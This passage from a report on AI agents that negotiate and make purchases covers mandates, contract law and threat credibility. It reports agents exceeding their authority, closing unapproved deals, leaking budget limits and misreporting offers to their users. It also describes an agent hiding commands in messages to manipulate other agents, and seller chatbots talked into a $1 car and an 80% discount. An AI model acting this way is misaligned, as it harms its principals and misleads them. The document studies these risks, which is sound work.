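| Closed payment | The exact amount, payee and card, and the hash of the checkout | The manager if she is present, otherwise the agent | The same payment companies |

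The open mandates contain the agent's public key so that no other agent can use them. The checks must also run in conventional code, because AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent as a potential attacker. One safeguard still relies on the agent, which must not use the same open mandate for a second basket unless the seller rejected the first, so a payment company would be wise to keep its own count of each mandate's uses. A supplier who is unsure what the manager wants can refuse to go ahead until she returns to confirm.

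The protocol would not have prevented the original misunderstanding, which began with an email about a hold and involved no payment. It might still help indirectly, because if real orders in the furniture trade came with signed mandates, a supplier who received "Please hold 200 chairs" without one would have good reason to treat it as an enquiry, much as a foreign ministry would treat a proposal from a visitor without full powers.

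### What the card networks offer

Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. The agent signs the requests it sends to a shop's website, and the shop checks the signature against a directory of approved agents. The signature includes a tag that distinguishes browsing from paying. A supplier could therefore see that the forty visits to his product page came from a recognised agent that was only looking, which he couldn't learn from an AP2 mandate. But as Visa first published it, the protocol did not show him any limits that the manager herself had signed, so it is better for identifying the agent than for establishing what she wants it to buy.

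American Express has focused on who pays when something goes wrong. According to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, in November 2026 the company was the only credit card provider that protected customers against incorrect purchases by AI. That protection is probably worth more to a customer with an unwanted parcel than a perfect set of signatures.

### What a valid mandate doesn't settle

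An agent can have a genuine mandate and still make the wrong purchase. *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) describes a hypothetical family that asks an agent to plan a holiday for up to $5,000. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that drops the checked bags. The family authorised every payment, and every company delivered what the agent ordered. In Wagman's view, a signature can't prove that the agent understood the family's preferences or acted in their interest.

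Wagman runs an AI company and so may have a stake in what the industry builds next, but AP2's own specification supports her. It treats verified mandates as evidence of what the user and each company saw, and leaves others to handle disputes.

Purchases within a spending limit can cause the same trouble in an office. The law firm FBT Gibbons gives the example of a user who tells an agent to reorder "the usual printer toner". The usual toner is out of stock, so the agent, acting within its settings, buys a substitute from a new seller and pays extra for overnight delivery. The seller can show that the account was genuine, the payment valid and the toner delivered, but the office can still argue that it never agreed to a different brand from a seller it didn't know. Card companies' procedures for reversing payments work better for stolen cards than for this kind of complaint.

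In "Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money" (*Fortune*, 2026), Aashis Luitel describes a clearer breach. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders it anyway. The retailer has a valid access token, which the user may have approved weeks earlier. The AI company has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task. Luitel wants a chain of evidence that links the account, the agent and the task across all three companies, with a check before each action. A US Senate bill from July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would make some agents keep records of what they do, but would not expressly require such a chain.

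AP2 could stop the shirt order if the retailer required a mandate, because the user never signed one for a purchase. It would not stop the toner order if the user had signed a mandate that allowed substitutes. Mandates are therefore much better at stopping an agent that exceeds its limits than one that chooses badly within them.

More detailed mandates would narrow the gap. Wagman suggests conditions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". AP2 lets developers add new conditions, but each needs an exact method for checking it. Software can check a refund policy if the seller states it in a standard form, and probably the distance to a beach, but not whether a family will like the hotel.

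### Who pays for an unwanted purchase

For now, the user is usually held responsible for what an agent buys. Aaron Painter, who runs the identity-checking company Nametag, told Kiplinger that banks regard a purchase as the user's responsibility if she authorised the AI to act. Wagman adds that no rule determines who is responsible among the user who gave a vague instruction, the company whose model misread it, the seller whose agent got better terms, the platform that ranked the options and the firm that processed the payment.

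She suggests charging the loss to whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Card companies did something similar when they moved certain fraud losses to whichever party had not adopted chip technology. Under her test, the AI company should pay for the shirt, because it alone had the instruction not to buy. The toner is harder because the answer depends on who wrote the rule on substitutes. If the AI company supplied it as a default, the company was best placed to prevent the mistake, but if the office wrote it, the office should probably pay.

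Until somebody settles this, the user can at least limit her losses. Painter recommends giving the agent a separate account with a small balance and setting up instant alerts for every payment. If something goes wrong, she should contact the bank quickly, dispute the charge in writing, cut off the agent's access and take screenshots of the transactions.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, avoids much of the problem by asking the user to approve every purchase. Wagman expects the approval step to disappear and thinks it should, because an agent that always asks is only "a faster checkout button". But that may be all the manager needs to buy 200 chairs.

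### What a careful recipient should check

The supplier can protect himself too. Before he pulls stock from sale, he should:

1. Confirm that the agent works for the firm, using a phone number from an old invoice or the firm's website, not from the email.
2. Compare the request with the agent's stated limits. If an agent that "cannot place orders" writes "We'll take 200", he should ask the manager.
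3. If there is a mandate, check the signature and the expiry time, and make sure that it covers this item, quantity and seller.
4. Ask whether the order makes sense for this customer. A valid signature doesn't explain why a firm with twelve employees wants 200 chairs.
5. Tell a person at the firm how he has recorded the request, for example "Held until 5 p.m. on Friday. This is not an order."
6. Keep a copy of the agent's messages and of the terms as they stood that day.

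Anyone checking an agent's authority should be especially careful not to treat one kind of evidence as another. FBT Gibbons points out that a genuine login, a valid card and a recognised platform each prove something different, and that none of them proves that a manager authorised a particular purchase.

These checks take time, so they have to be worth it. In the earlier example, a real order would earn the supplier £2,000 and a pointless hold would cost him £500. He puts the chance of an order at 0.40 when an AI agent sends the email, so he could expect to make £500 by holding the chairs. If a phone call would tell him for certain whether the firm has decided to buy, he would hold them only for a real order and expect to make 0.4 × £2,000 = £800. The call is therefore worth £300, and it costs him perhaps £5 of his time.

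When the email comes from a human buyer, the chance of an order is 0.80 and the same call is worth £100. So the supplier has more reason to phone when an AI is writing. But if his profit and costs shrink in line with the order, the call is worth £1.50 per chair, so he needn't phone about an enquiry for three chairs.

### Whether disclosure backfires

A principal may reasonably worry that people will treat her worse once they know she uses an AI, and there is good evidence that some do. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment on sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as well as skilled human staff, but announcing the chatbot at the start of the call cut purchases by about 80%. The "AI" label also cost players money in the bargaining game described earlier.

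The manager is in a better position than those chatbots because she is a customer who might spend £12,000, which gives a supplier a reason to be patient. The players in the bargaining game had only a label and could not tell their partners what the AI was allowed to agree to or who could confirm a deal. That information might reassure a supplier who would otherwise ignore the email.

Disclosure also makes the seller take the buyer less seriously. On the earlier figures, a label lowers his estimate of the chance of an order from about 0.53 to 0.40. A buyer who is only comparing prices should welcome this, since she doesn't want him to set chairs aside because of a misunderstanding. A buyer who has decided to buy loses credibility, but she can regain it with a purchase order or a signed mandate. Still, few serious buyers would choose to disclose if it lowered the seller's estimate, which is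 a good argument for making disclosure compulsory.

The other worry is that the supplier will exploit what he learns, as he could if the agent announced that it may pay up to £65 a chair. The manager can avoid this by disclosing only what kinds of thing the agent can agree to, and not the most she would pay. An envoy's full powers similarly show that he may sign, but not the worst terms his government would accept. AP2 also keeps her budget separate by putting it in the payment mandate, which goes to the payment companies and not to the supplier, unless he processes his own payments.

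He might also try to talk the agent into a commitment, now that he knows no human is reading. But he gains very little by coaxing it into writing "confirmed" if it has told him that it cannot place orders, so that disclosure helps the manager.

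## Negotiating without committing by accident

After the agent tells the supplier that it cannot place orders, it still has to bargain with him. Lawyers sort the messages in a negotiation into a few standard types, each with its usual effect. An agent that sends the wrong type can lose a good price or buy 200 chairs without using the word "order".

The table shows the usual effects under English law if the agent has actual or apparent authority to buy. Most other legal systems treat these moves similarly.

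| Move | What the agent might write | What it normally commits the manager to |
|---|---|---|
| Enquiry | "What do 200 chairs cost?" | Nothing |
| Invitation | "We are inviting quotes for 200 chairs" | Nothing, and she can ignore every reply |
| Offer | "We'll take 200 at £55" | Buying at £55 if the supplier agrees before she withdraws |
| Counter-offer | "£60 is too much, but we'll pay £55" | The same, and she can no longer insist on £60 |
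| Concession | "All right, we'll pay £57" | Buying at £57 if the supplier agrees |
| Acceptance | "Agreed at £57" | Buying at once, usually on the supplier's terms |
| Silence | No reply | Usually nothing |

An offer is riskier than it looks because the supplier can close the deal by accepting it. The manager might tell her agent to ask before it accepts anything. But if the agent writes "We'll take 200 at £55" and the supplier answers "Done", they have a contract even though the agent never accepted anything. So she needs to approve its offers too. English law lets her withdraw an offer until the supplier accepts it, but if he also uses software, he may accept within seconds.

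If several suppliers accept the same offer, the manager has bought several lots of chairs. The agent can therefore invite quotes from as many suppliers as it likes, but it should make an offer to only one at a time. It also has to keep promises out of its invitations, because "We will buy from whoever quotes the lowest price" may well count as an offer to everyone who receives it.

An acceptance has to match the offer, so "Yes, if you can deliver on Tuesday" is a counter-offer. Accepting an offer means accepting all its terms, not only the price. Patel gives the example of a household agent that buys a suitable replacement product and, under the seller's terms, signs its user up for a recurring subscription.

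Not replying to an offer is safer, because silence usually doesn't count as acceptance. In *Felthouse v Bindley* (1862), a man offered his nephew £30 15s for a horse and wrote that he would consider it his if he heard no more about it. The nephew never replied, and the court held that there had been no sale. But silence can commit the principal if the agent has written "Go ahead unless you hear from us by Friday", or if silence meant yes in earlier deals.

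### How haggling can lose a good price

A counter-offer ends the original offer. In *Hyde v Wrench* (1840), the owner of a farm offered to sell it for £1,000. The buyer offered £950, the owner refused, and the buyer then tried to accept the original £1,000. The court held that he was too late because his £950 counter-offer had ended the original offer.

A question about an offer doesn't end the offer. In *Stevenson v McLean* (1880), a seller offered iron at 40 shillings a ton for cash, and the buyers asked by telegram whether he would accept 40 for delivery over two months. The judge treated this as an enquiry, so the buyers could still accept the original offer.

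The difference matters for an agent with a standing instruction to try for a discount. If a supplier offers chairs at £60 and the agent replies "We'll pay £55", the supplier no longer has to sell at £60. He will often just repeat his price, but if another buyer has turned up, he can ask for £65. The agent can avoid this risk by asking "Could you do any better than £60?" instead.

### The message that makes the contract

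Suppose the manager lets her agent discuss prices but not buy. The agent asks what 200 chairs would cost, and the supplier offers them at £60 each, delivered, until Friday. The agent replies, "We'd take 200 at £55." The supplier says £57 is the best he can do. The agent answers, "£57 works for us, thanks. Please send the invoice." If the agent appears to have authority to buy, a contract for £11,400 forms when the supplier receives this last message.

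It could have formed even earlier. If the supplier had answered "Done" to £55, his message would have completed a contract for £11,000.

| The agent's message | Its effect | Safer wording |
|---|---|---|
| "What would 200 chairs cost, delivered?" | None | No change needed |
| "We'd take 200 at £55" | Ends the £60 offer and lets the supplier close at £55 | "Could you do any better than £60? We are still considering your quote." |
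| "£57 works for us, thanks. Please send the invoice." | Forms the contract | "Thanks. I'll show your £57 quote to our office manager, who will decide by Friday. This is not an order." |

The only figure in the safer version of the second message is the supplier's own price, so the message doesn't reveal what the manager would pay.

### What a concession gives away

A concession no longer binds anyone once the supplier rejects it, but he can still learn from it. Suppose the manager's limit is £60 and her agent offers £50, then £55, then £57.50. The increases are £5 and £2.50. If each further increase is half the one before, the remaining ones add up to £2.50, which takes the price to £60. The supplier can work this out without being told the limit. Even if they don't reach a deal, he can start at £60 next August.

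Increases of irregular size would make the limit harder to work out. Asking for something in return for each concession, as in "We could look at £57 if you include assembly", also helps, because the supplier then can't tell how much of the increase is for the assembly.

Many agents tell the other side their principal's limit. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, had 17 open-weight models negotiate for simulated people over matters such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. The agents disclosed the limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. In one negotiation, a broadband company offered a customer a $140 credit. Her agent asked for $165 but added that she would complain to the regulator if they could not agree on at least $145, and the company settled at $145.

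Liu also measured how much such a sentence worsens the deal, on a scale where 0 is a deal exactly at the principal's limit and 1 is the best deal available. A simple rule-based agent averaged 0.70, but its average fell to 0 with one added sentence stating the limit. This is a worst case, because Liu programmed the other side to offer exactly the limit whenever it learned one, and existing AI negotiators often fail to take advantage of a limit they learn.

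The manager can lose money this way even if her limit is generous. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that some buying agents with large budgets paid more than the retail price. This often happened after the seller's agent asked about the budget early on and the buyer's agent answered, despite instructions not to reveal the figure unless necessary.

### How often agents exceed their authority

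Liu's experiment is also the most direct test of unauthorised commitments. Each simulated principal set two thresholds. The agent could accept deals better than the first without asking, had to ask about deals between the two, and could never accept anything worse than the second. Depending on the model, agents closed a deal between the thresholds without asking, or shared a protected document without permission, in 2% to 23% of negotiations. They accepted a deal worse than the second threshold in 1% to 26% of negotiations.

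When the principal tightened the limit partway through a negotiation, 13% of the agreements that followed met the old limit but not the new one. Overall, 48% of agreements breached at least one duty to the principal, although that figure includes agreements in which the agent leaked secrets but stayed within its authority. Liu tested fairly small models with their step-by-step reasoning turned off or down, so the best current models would probably do better.

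Zhu and colleagues had nine older models bargain over real products, including cars, electronics and houses. Buying agents exceeded their budgets in 0.4% to 11.8% of cases, and selling agents sold below cost in 0.3% to 7.9%. No buyer overspent when the budget covered the retail price. Overspending happened when the budget was tight or too small for any sensible deal, and the agent should have walked away.

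An agent can also agree to something that nobody thought to forbid. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop that a Claude model ran in the company's offices. An employee asked the shop to fix a price in advance for a large amount of onions in January. The agent was ready to go ahead until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. It also began negotiating a $10 hourly wage with an employee who had reported shoplifting, although it had no authority to hire anyone. Staff were often trying to trick the agent, so these incidents can't show how often agents make such commitments.

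*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* includes a similar case from a simulated pay negotiation. An agent offered a lower hourly rate in return for guaranteed follow-on work, which was not among the terms under discussion. Agents proposed or accepted such terms in about 1% of negotiations, whether or not a simulated user took part.

### Experiments on prices and choices

Most research on AI negotiators measures how good their deals are, not whether anyone authorised the deals. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest example, an MIT-led competition. In it, 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for agents, which then played about 120,000 negotiations. Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals but got less out of each one, while those with more dominant instructions got more.

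The competition did not measure unauthorised commitments, but it recorded the agents' wording. Warm agents thanked the other side much more often, which could cause problems for the manager, since a supplier could read "Great, thank you" as an acceptance. They also used more phrases like "we could" and "would you", which help keep a message from becoming an offer. So the manager could ask for a friendly agent, as long as it thanks suppliers for their quotes and not for their "confirmation".

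The agent that claimed the most value got other agents to reveal their negotiating positions by hiding commands in its messages. Vaccaro and colleagues report that the other agents rated it among the worst to deal with.

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied how agents choose between sellers in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market from Microsoft where agents for customers dealt with agents for restaurants and building contractors. All the models favoured the first proposal they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, and hardly ever chose the third. The manager wants to compare suppliers, so an agent like this could fail her without breaking any limit.

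In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), one of two later experiments with real goods, agents traded belongings for 69 employees and closed 186 deals without asking anyone to approve them. The median price across all the experiment's runs was $12. Agents on the stronger of two Claude models sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less, but employees with the weaker model didn't notice they were worse off. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference.

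In the sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices sent agents to trade books. The choice of model again mattered more than the instructions. After a five-minute chat, agents correctly predicted which of two books their users would prefer for 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Employees in both projects gave their agents full power to trade, so we can learn little from the results about how often agents exceed their authority.

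### The one-dollar car and the 80% discount

Sellers' bots can be talked into offers too. In December 2023, Chris Bakke told the ChatGPT-based chatbot on the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, to agree with anything the customer said and to describe every answer as a legally binding offer. He then asked for a Tahoe, which costs more than $50,000, and said his budget was one dollar. The bot agreed and called the deal a legally binding offer, but the dealer did not sell him the car.

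A low price does not by itself prevent a contract, but it is evidence of what the dealer meant. A reasonable customer would know that no dealer sells a new Tahoe for a dollar, and Bakke had just told the bot what to say. Nothing the dealer had done suggested that the chatbot had authority to make such a sale.

An American court used similar reasoning in *Leonard v. Pepsico* (1999). A Pepsi advertisement jokingly offered a Harrier fighter jet for seven million reward points, and a viewer sent in about $700,000 to buy the points. The judge held that no reasonable person would have taken the advertisement as a serious offer.

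An 80% discount is less obviously absurd, because shops sometimes discount old stock that heavily. According to a social media post relayed in Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a customer spent an hour persuading a small British company's chatbot to create a discount and keep increasing it. The chatbot eventually gave him a code for 80% off. The checkout rejected the code, so he typed it into the comments on an order of more than £8,000 and paid a deposit. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit.

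Hinojosa argues, based on apparent authority, that businesses should generally honor their chatbots' promises. But this customer has a weak case, because he had spent an hour pushing the discount up and the rejected code gave him a good reason to check with a person. He would have had a much stronger claim if the chatbot had offered him 10% off straight away and the code had worked. In that case a refund might not have been enough, because a buyer can usually claim the extra cost of getting the same goods elsewhere.

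So the law gives the least protection against plausible mistakes. Under the mistake rules, the manager can probably escape an order at £600 a chair. But if her agent agrees to £66 when it could have had £60, she will almost certainly have to pay the extra £1,200, since the supplier has no reason to suspect a mistake. A filter that blocks only absurd prices therefore helps her little. Hers should block any price more than a few per cent above the best quote.

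### The case for letting the agent commit

An agent that can close deals without waiting for approval is faster, which may especially help sellers. If buyers' agents behave like those in Microsoft's simulation, a seller who waits an hour for approval will usually lose to one who answers at once. Bansal and colleagues estimate that the first proposal had a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Buyers also benefit from speed when stock is short.

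The other advantage is credibility. In "An Essay on Bargaining" (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a negotiator can gain by being unable to give way. His example is a house buyer who makes a binding bet that he will not pay more than a certain price. If the seller knows about the bet and would rather sell at that price than not at all, he has to accept it.

The manager could do something similar by letting her agent buy at up to £57. If the supplier believes this is the limit, he can be sure of a sale now by agreeing to £57. If she has to confirm every deal, he may hold back his last discount in case she asks for a lower price. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) suggests that companies' existing controls, such as a limit on the number of rounds or an automatic profit check, might also make a position more credible, but leaves testing this to future research.

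To use the £57 cap in this way, she has to tell the supplier about it. She can still keep her own limit secret, as advised, because the agent's limit can be lower. If she would pay up to £60 herself, the agent can truthfully say that it has no authority above £57. She will lose some credibility if she then steps in and pays £59.

Claiming a position is fixed doesn't seem to help much. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, one simulated user described a figure as a strong target and told the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent called it "non-negotiable" anyway. Agents presented a flexible preference as fixed in about 17% of negotiations when a user took part and 3% when none did. Doing so had almost no relation to how good a deal they got.

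### The case for confirming every deal

Confirmation gives the manager a chance to catch a bad deal before it binds her. Suppose the supplier offers £57 and the next best quote is £60, so the deal would save her £600. If there is a 20% chance that another buyer takes the chairs while she decides, waiting costs her £120 on average. Her time costs another £5. As before, an unwanted order costs £1,500 to cancel, and she catches 90% of the bad ones. Confirmation is worthwhile if

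p × 0.9 × £1,500 > £125

where p is the probability that the agent's deal is one she would reject. The break-even point is about 9%. The breach rates that Liu found, between 2% and 23%, fall on both sides of it, although they don't measure quite the same thing. If nobody else wants the chairs, waiting costs only the £5, and the break-even point falls to about 0.4%. So unless she is in a hurry, she should nearly always confirm.

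For a one-off order of 200 chairs, she can usually wait a few hours. For printer paper every fortnight, she could let the agent buy it from a named supplier at up to a fixed price and ask her about anything else. Project Deal suggests that small purchases can go well without approval, though one employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic says the experiment does not reflect how it thinks people should use agents in the real world.

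If she does confirm, she should see the supplier's message and terms, because the agent's summary may be wrong. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, a simulated user had to consent to the final deal, but agents gave their own user false or incomplete reports in 13% of negotiations. The rate ranged from 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5. One agent told its user the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48.

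Her own involvement also matters. Agents earned 13.7% more on average when the user took part throughout. The gain disappeared when the user answered every question with a phrase like "I'll leave it to you". When the user had a proper conversation with the agent at the start and then gave such answers, the gain was about half as large. So it makes sense for her to spend ten minutes on the brief, even if she plans to do little more than approve the final deal.

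Getting a second AI to approve deals may not save her the trouble. In Project Vend, Anthropic added an AI "CEO" to make its AI shopkeeper more disciplined, but the CEO approved requests to go easy on customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic points out that both ran on the same model and so shared many weaknesses. Making the shopkeeper check prices and delivery times before answering customers helped more.

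Software can enforce the confirmation. Liu gave one model a code check on binding steps, which removed nearly all the unauthorised agreements. The check did not read messages, so it could not stop the agent from revealing the limit. Binding steps were also easier to detect than they would be for the manager's software, because the agent in the experiment labelled each move "propose" or "accept".

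The check should also use the limit that applies when the deal closes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical company that mistakenly authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then corrects the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent looked up its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal for more than $10,000. It would have avoided this by asking the company for confirmation just before committing. A marketplace could also give buyers a short cooling-off period, though suppliers will want to know about it before they turn other customers away.

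## Avoiding unintended threats and escalation

Suppose the manager approves the purchase at £57 a chair, but the chairs haven't arrived by the delivery date. Her limits let the agent ask once when they will come, but forbid it to mention lawyers, bad reviews or closing the account. The supplier can still feel threatened by a message within these limits. His response depends partly on whether he thinks she would carry out the threat.

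### What makes a threat believable

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling pointed out that someone who makes a threat says he will do something he would rather not do. Closing the account would hurt the manager too, because she would have to start again with another supplier and wait even longer. Once the deadline has passed, punishing this supplier gains her nothing. He can see that too, so he has little reason to believe her. To convince him, she would have to commit herself in advance, like Schelling's house buyer with his binding bet, so that backing down would be worse for her than going ahead.

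*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for a leader to make a threat credible. He ties his hands by doing something that will hurt him only if he fails to follow through, such as making a public threat that voters will remember. He sinks costs by spending money up front, for example on mobilising troops. The manager would tie her hands if she told her director, with the supplier copied in, that she will drop the supplier unless the chairs come by Friday. She would sink costs if she paid a solicitor £400 to write to the supplier.

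In Fearon's model, leaders can tie their hands with a public threat or spend money on mobilising troops, and they never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. A leader who makes a public threat loses nothing if the other side gives way, whereas money spent on mobilising troops is gone whatever happens. But if the other side stands firm, the threat makes it hard for him to retreat. The political scientist Slantchev argues that military moves both use up money and tie a leader's hands. A non-refundable deposit with a rival supplier would be the office equivalent, since it costs the manager money now and makes it easier for her to leave her current supplier later.

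### What a free threat can convey

Most people find it unpleasant to write a threatening email, which deters some who don't mean the threat. An AI agent doesn't have this reluctance unless its developer or user has instilled it.

Suppose that 10 out of 100 customers with a late delivery would really leave, and that all 10 say so. If 9 of the other 90 bluff, a supplier who receives a threat should think there is a 10 in 19 chance, or 53%, that the customer means it. If all 100 customers have agents that routinely threaten to leave, the chance is 10%, the same as before the threat, so the supplier learns nothing from it about this customer.

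Trager (2024), in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, notes that between bitter adversaries, threats that don't directly harm the side making them sometimes can't change the other side's beliefs at all. But scholars have found several ways in which such talk can still carry information. In one, which Trager proposed, a state has a reason not to make threats lightly because it suffers when others think it hostile. This works only if whoever makes the threat takes that harm into account. If the manager's agent ignores it, the supplier learns nothing about whether she would leave, but he may still resent the email and put her order at the back of the queue.

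Software could also make a threat more believable than a person can. The manager could set her agent to close the account at noon on Friday and tell the supplier that she can't stop it. That would commit her firmly, but the agent would close the account even if the lorry were stuck in traffic ten minutes away.

### The diplomat who won't pass on bluffs

The political scientist David Lindsey found another way for cheap words to carry weight. In "Diplomacy Through Agents", a chapter of his thesis, Lindsey (2016), in *Essays on Information and Conflict*, models a leader who speaks to a foreign government through a diplomat. The game runs as follows:

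1. The leader picks a diplomat. Everyone knows how far the diplomat sympathises with the foreign country.
2. The foreign government adopts a policy that benefits it. The leader and the diplomat know how much the policy helps or harms the leader, but the foreign government doesn't.
3. The diplomat supports the policy or objects to it. Neither message costs anything.
4. The foreign government drops the policy or keeps it.
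5. If it keeps the policy, the leader can accept this or force a change, for example through sanctions, a lawsuit or war. Force always succeeds, but it hurts both sides.

Let x be the policy's value to the leader, which is negative if it harms him, and let c be the harm a conflict would do him. He will use force only if x is below −c. The diplomat shares his interests but also gets extra satisfaction, β, from letting the foreign country have its way, so she objects only if x is below −β. If β is zero, she objects to every policy that harms the leader, including many he would never fight over, and those objections are bluffs. As β rises, she objects to fewer of the policies he wouldn't fight over, so each objection she makes is more likely to be serious.

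The foreign government weighs what the policy is worth to it, f, against its own cost of conflict, k. If q is the probability that an objection is serious, it gives way when

f < k × q ÷ (1 − q)

In Lindsey's example, each side loses 1 in a conflict, the policy is usually worth about 2 to the foreign government, and the leader would fight over half of all policies. The table shows his results, and the remaining figures are calculated from his assumptions.

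| Diplomat's bias (β) | Objections per 100 policies | Bluffs among them | Foreign government gives way | Conflict | Leader's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 34 | 1% | 49% | −0.60 |
| 0.49 | 69 | 19 | 69% | 0.5% | 0.04 |
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 50% | 0% | −0.10 |

With an unbiased diplomat, q is about 0.6 and the foreign government gives way only over policies worth less than about 1.5, which are rare. A bias of 0.49 raises q to 0.72, and this fairly small gain in credibility raises the threshold to about 2.6, so the government nearly always gives way, which prevents almost every conflict.

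In this example, the best bias for the leader is about 0.51. As the diplomat's bias increases, she first stops bluffing about minor issues, which loses the leader little and makes everything else she says more believable. The last bluffs she gives up are about policies he would almost fight over, where a successful bluff is worth a lot to him. Lindsey proves that the leader always does better with some bias than with none, but never chooses a diplomat who doesn't bluff at all, although the foreign government would prefer one.

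Lindsey's historical case is Walter Hines Page, the American ambassador in London from 1913 to 1918, whose fondness for Britain was well known. In 1913 President Wilson wanted Britain to stop supporting Victoriano Huerta, who had seized power in Mexico, but British diplomats there expected the Americans to change their minds. Wilson's view reached London through three channels, but the foreign secretary, Edward Grey, mentioned only Page in his memoirs and recalled believing him at once. Across eight disputes, Britain made concessions in the five where Page backed Wilson and held firm in the three where he didn't. This fits the model, though Page may simply have backed the demands that Britain found easiest to grant. Lindsey says that one of the five, over tolls on the Panama Canal, is weak evidence because Britain gave up so little.

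### Whether an AI agent could play this part

AI agents seem well suited to making credible threats, because they may rarely make any. *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that every model tested strongly preferred cooperative approaches. If suppliers knew that a manager's agent hardly ever made threats, they would take one seriously.

But the supplier can't know this. Page had made his sympathies public over years as a journalist and publisher, and *The Times* reported that London welcomed his appointment, whereas the supplier has only an email. He probably can't tell which model wrote it, and he can't see what the manager told it about being firm. The manager could describe her agent as mild-mannered, but she could say that even if it weren't true. A signed mandate wouldn't help him, because it shows what an agent may buy, not how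 readily it makes threats.

The diplomat also has to know how much the leader cares. Lindsey remarks that diplomats without this knowledge are of little value, and that Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, returned to Moscow as often as he could to keep up his contacts. The manager's agent usually doesn't know whether she would drop the supplier. It would have to ask her, and then delegating the email would save her little effort.

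A diplomat's credibility also depends on her freedom to stay silent. Lindsey quotes a former American ambassador, Brandon Grove, as saying that "there are some instructions that you must not carry out". In Lindsey's model, if the leader can punish a diplomat for holding back objections, she becomes more loyal but less believable, just as if he had chosen a less biased diplomat. An AI agent ordered to pass on every complaint would lose credibility in the same way, and the manager can rewrite her agent's instructions in a minute without the supplier noticing.

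An agent also loses nothing if the relationship breaks down, whereas Lindsey's diplomat suffers in a conflict. In the model, however, her losses affect what she says only if she is so sympathetic that she would otherwise let a conflict start over a policy she likes.

A fixed ban on threats still looks better than letting the agent make a few well-chosen ones. Under the model, telling suppliers about the ban may bring some benefit. If the agent writes in its first message, "Any complaint will come from our office manager herself", a complaint from her will stand out. She gives up the chance of a successful bluff, but someone who buys chairs every August can't bluff often anyway.

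### Threats made with numbers

An agent banned from using threatening words can still threaten through its actions. Between August 1996 and January 1997, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) auctioned 1,479 mobile phone licences across 493 local markets. Companies bid in rounds and could see every rival's bids. Bidding stayed open on every licence until no company wanted to raise a bid on any of them. *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) searched the 23,157 bids for signs that companies were warning each other off.

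Their clearest example is a contest between USWest and McLeod over Rochester, Minnesota, the FCC's market 378. In round 58 McLeod bid $795,000. In the next round USWest raised that to $875,000 and also bid $313,378 for Waterloo, Iowa, where nobody had challenged McLeod since round 24. McLeod had to bid $58,000 more than before to win Waterloo back. It bid on Rochester once more, and USWest then bid $62,378 for Marshalltown, another of McLeod's markets in Iowa. McLeod recovered Marshalltown but left Rochester to USWest, which won it for $1,059,000.

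USWest used the last three digits of its bids to state its demand, and those digits cost it almost nothing. The bids themselves made the demand believable, because they harmed McLeod and USWest risked having to buy Waterloo.

Cramton and Schwartz confirmed 37 such episodes. The company that retaliated won the licence it wanted in 12 of the 23 that used coded digits and in 7 of the 14 that didn't, so rivals apparently understood the punishment without the code. Only six of the 153 bidders signalled regularly, but they won about 40% of the spectrum. On two of the three blocks of licences, they paid $2.50 per resident, compared with $4.34 for everyone else. In 1997 the FCC moved to fine Mercury PCS $650,000. In later auctions it made companies choose from a short list of bid sizes, which left no room for a code.

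The final digits of a bid can mislead rivals. A bidder called NorthCoast ended many of its bids with 011 as a signature, which a rival could have mistaken for a warning about market 11. Cramton and Schwartz make no claim about what any bidder intended.

To separate retaliation from ordinary bidding, Cramton and Schwartz looked for a company that outbid a rival in a market it had shown no interest in for the previous ten rounds, just after losing a different licence to that rival that it still wanted. An AI agent could fit this pattern by chance. If a supplier refuses a discount on Monday and the agent cancels an unrelated order for desks with him on Tuesday because it has found cheaper ones, the supplier will probably think the agent's principal is punishing him.

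### Two disputes that agents started

Li's report of the OpenClaw agent that escalated an insurance dispute, discussed earlier, was second-hand. The customer gives his own account in a short post on OpenClaw's *Shoutouts*, a page of users' praise. He writes that his agent "accidentally started a fight with Lemonade Insurance" because it misinterpreted his response, and that after the agent's email the company began to reinvestigate his case instead of rejecting it straight away. Retellings have added to this account. United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* mentions an agent that filed a "legal rebuttal" to an insurance denial without being asked. This is probably the same case, but the customer doesn't mention a legal document.

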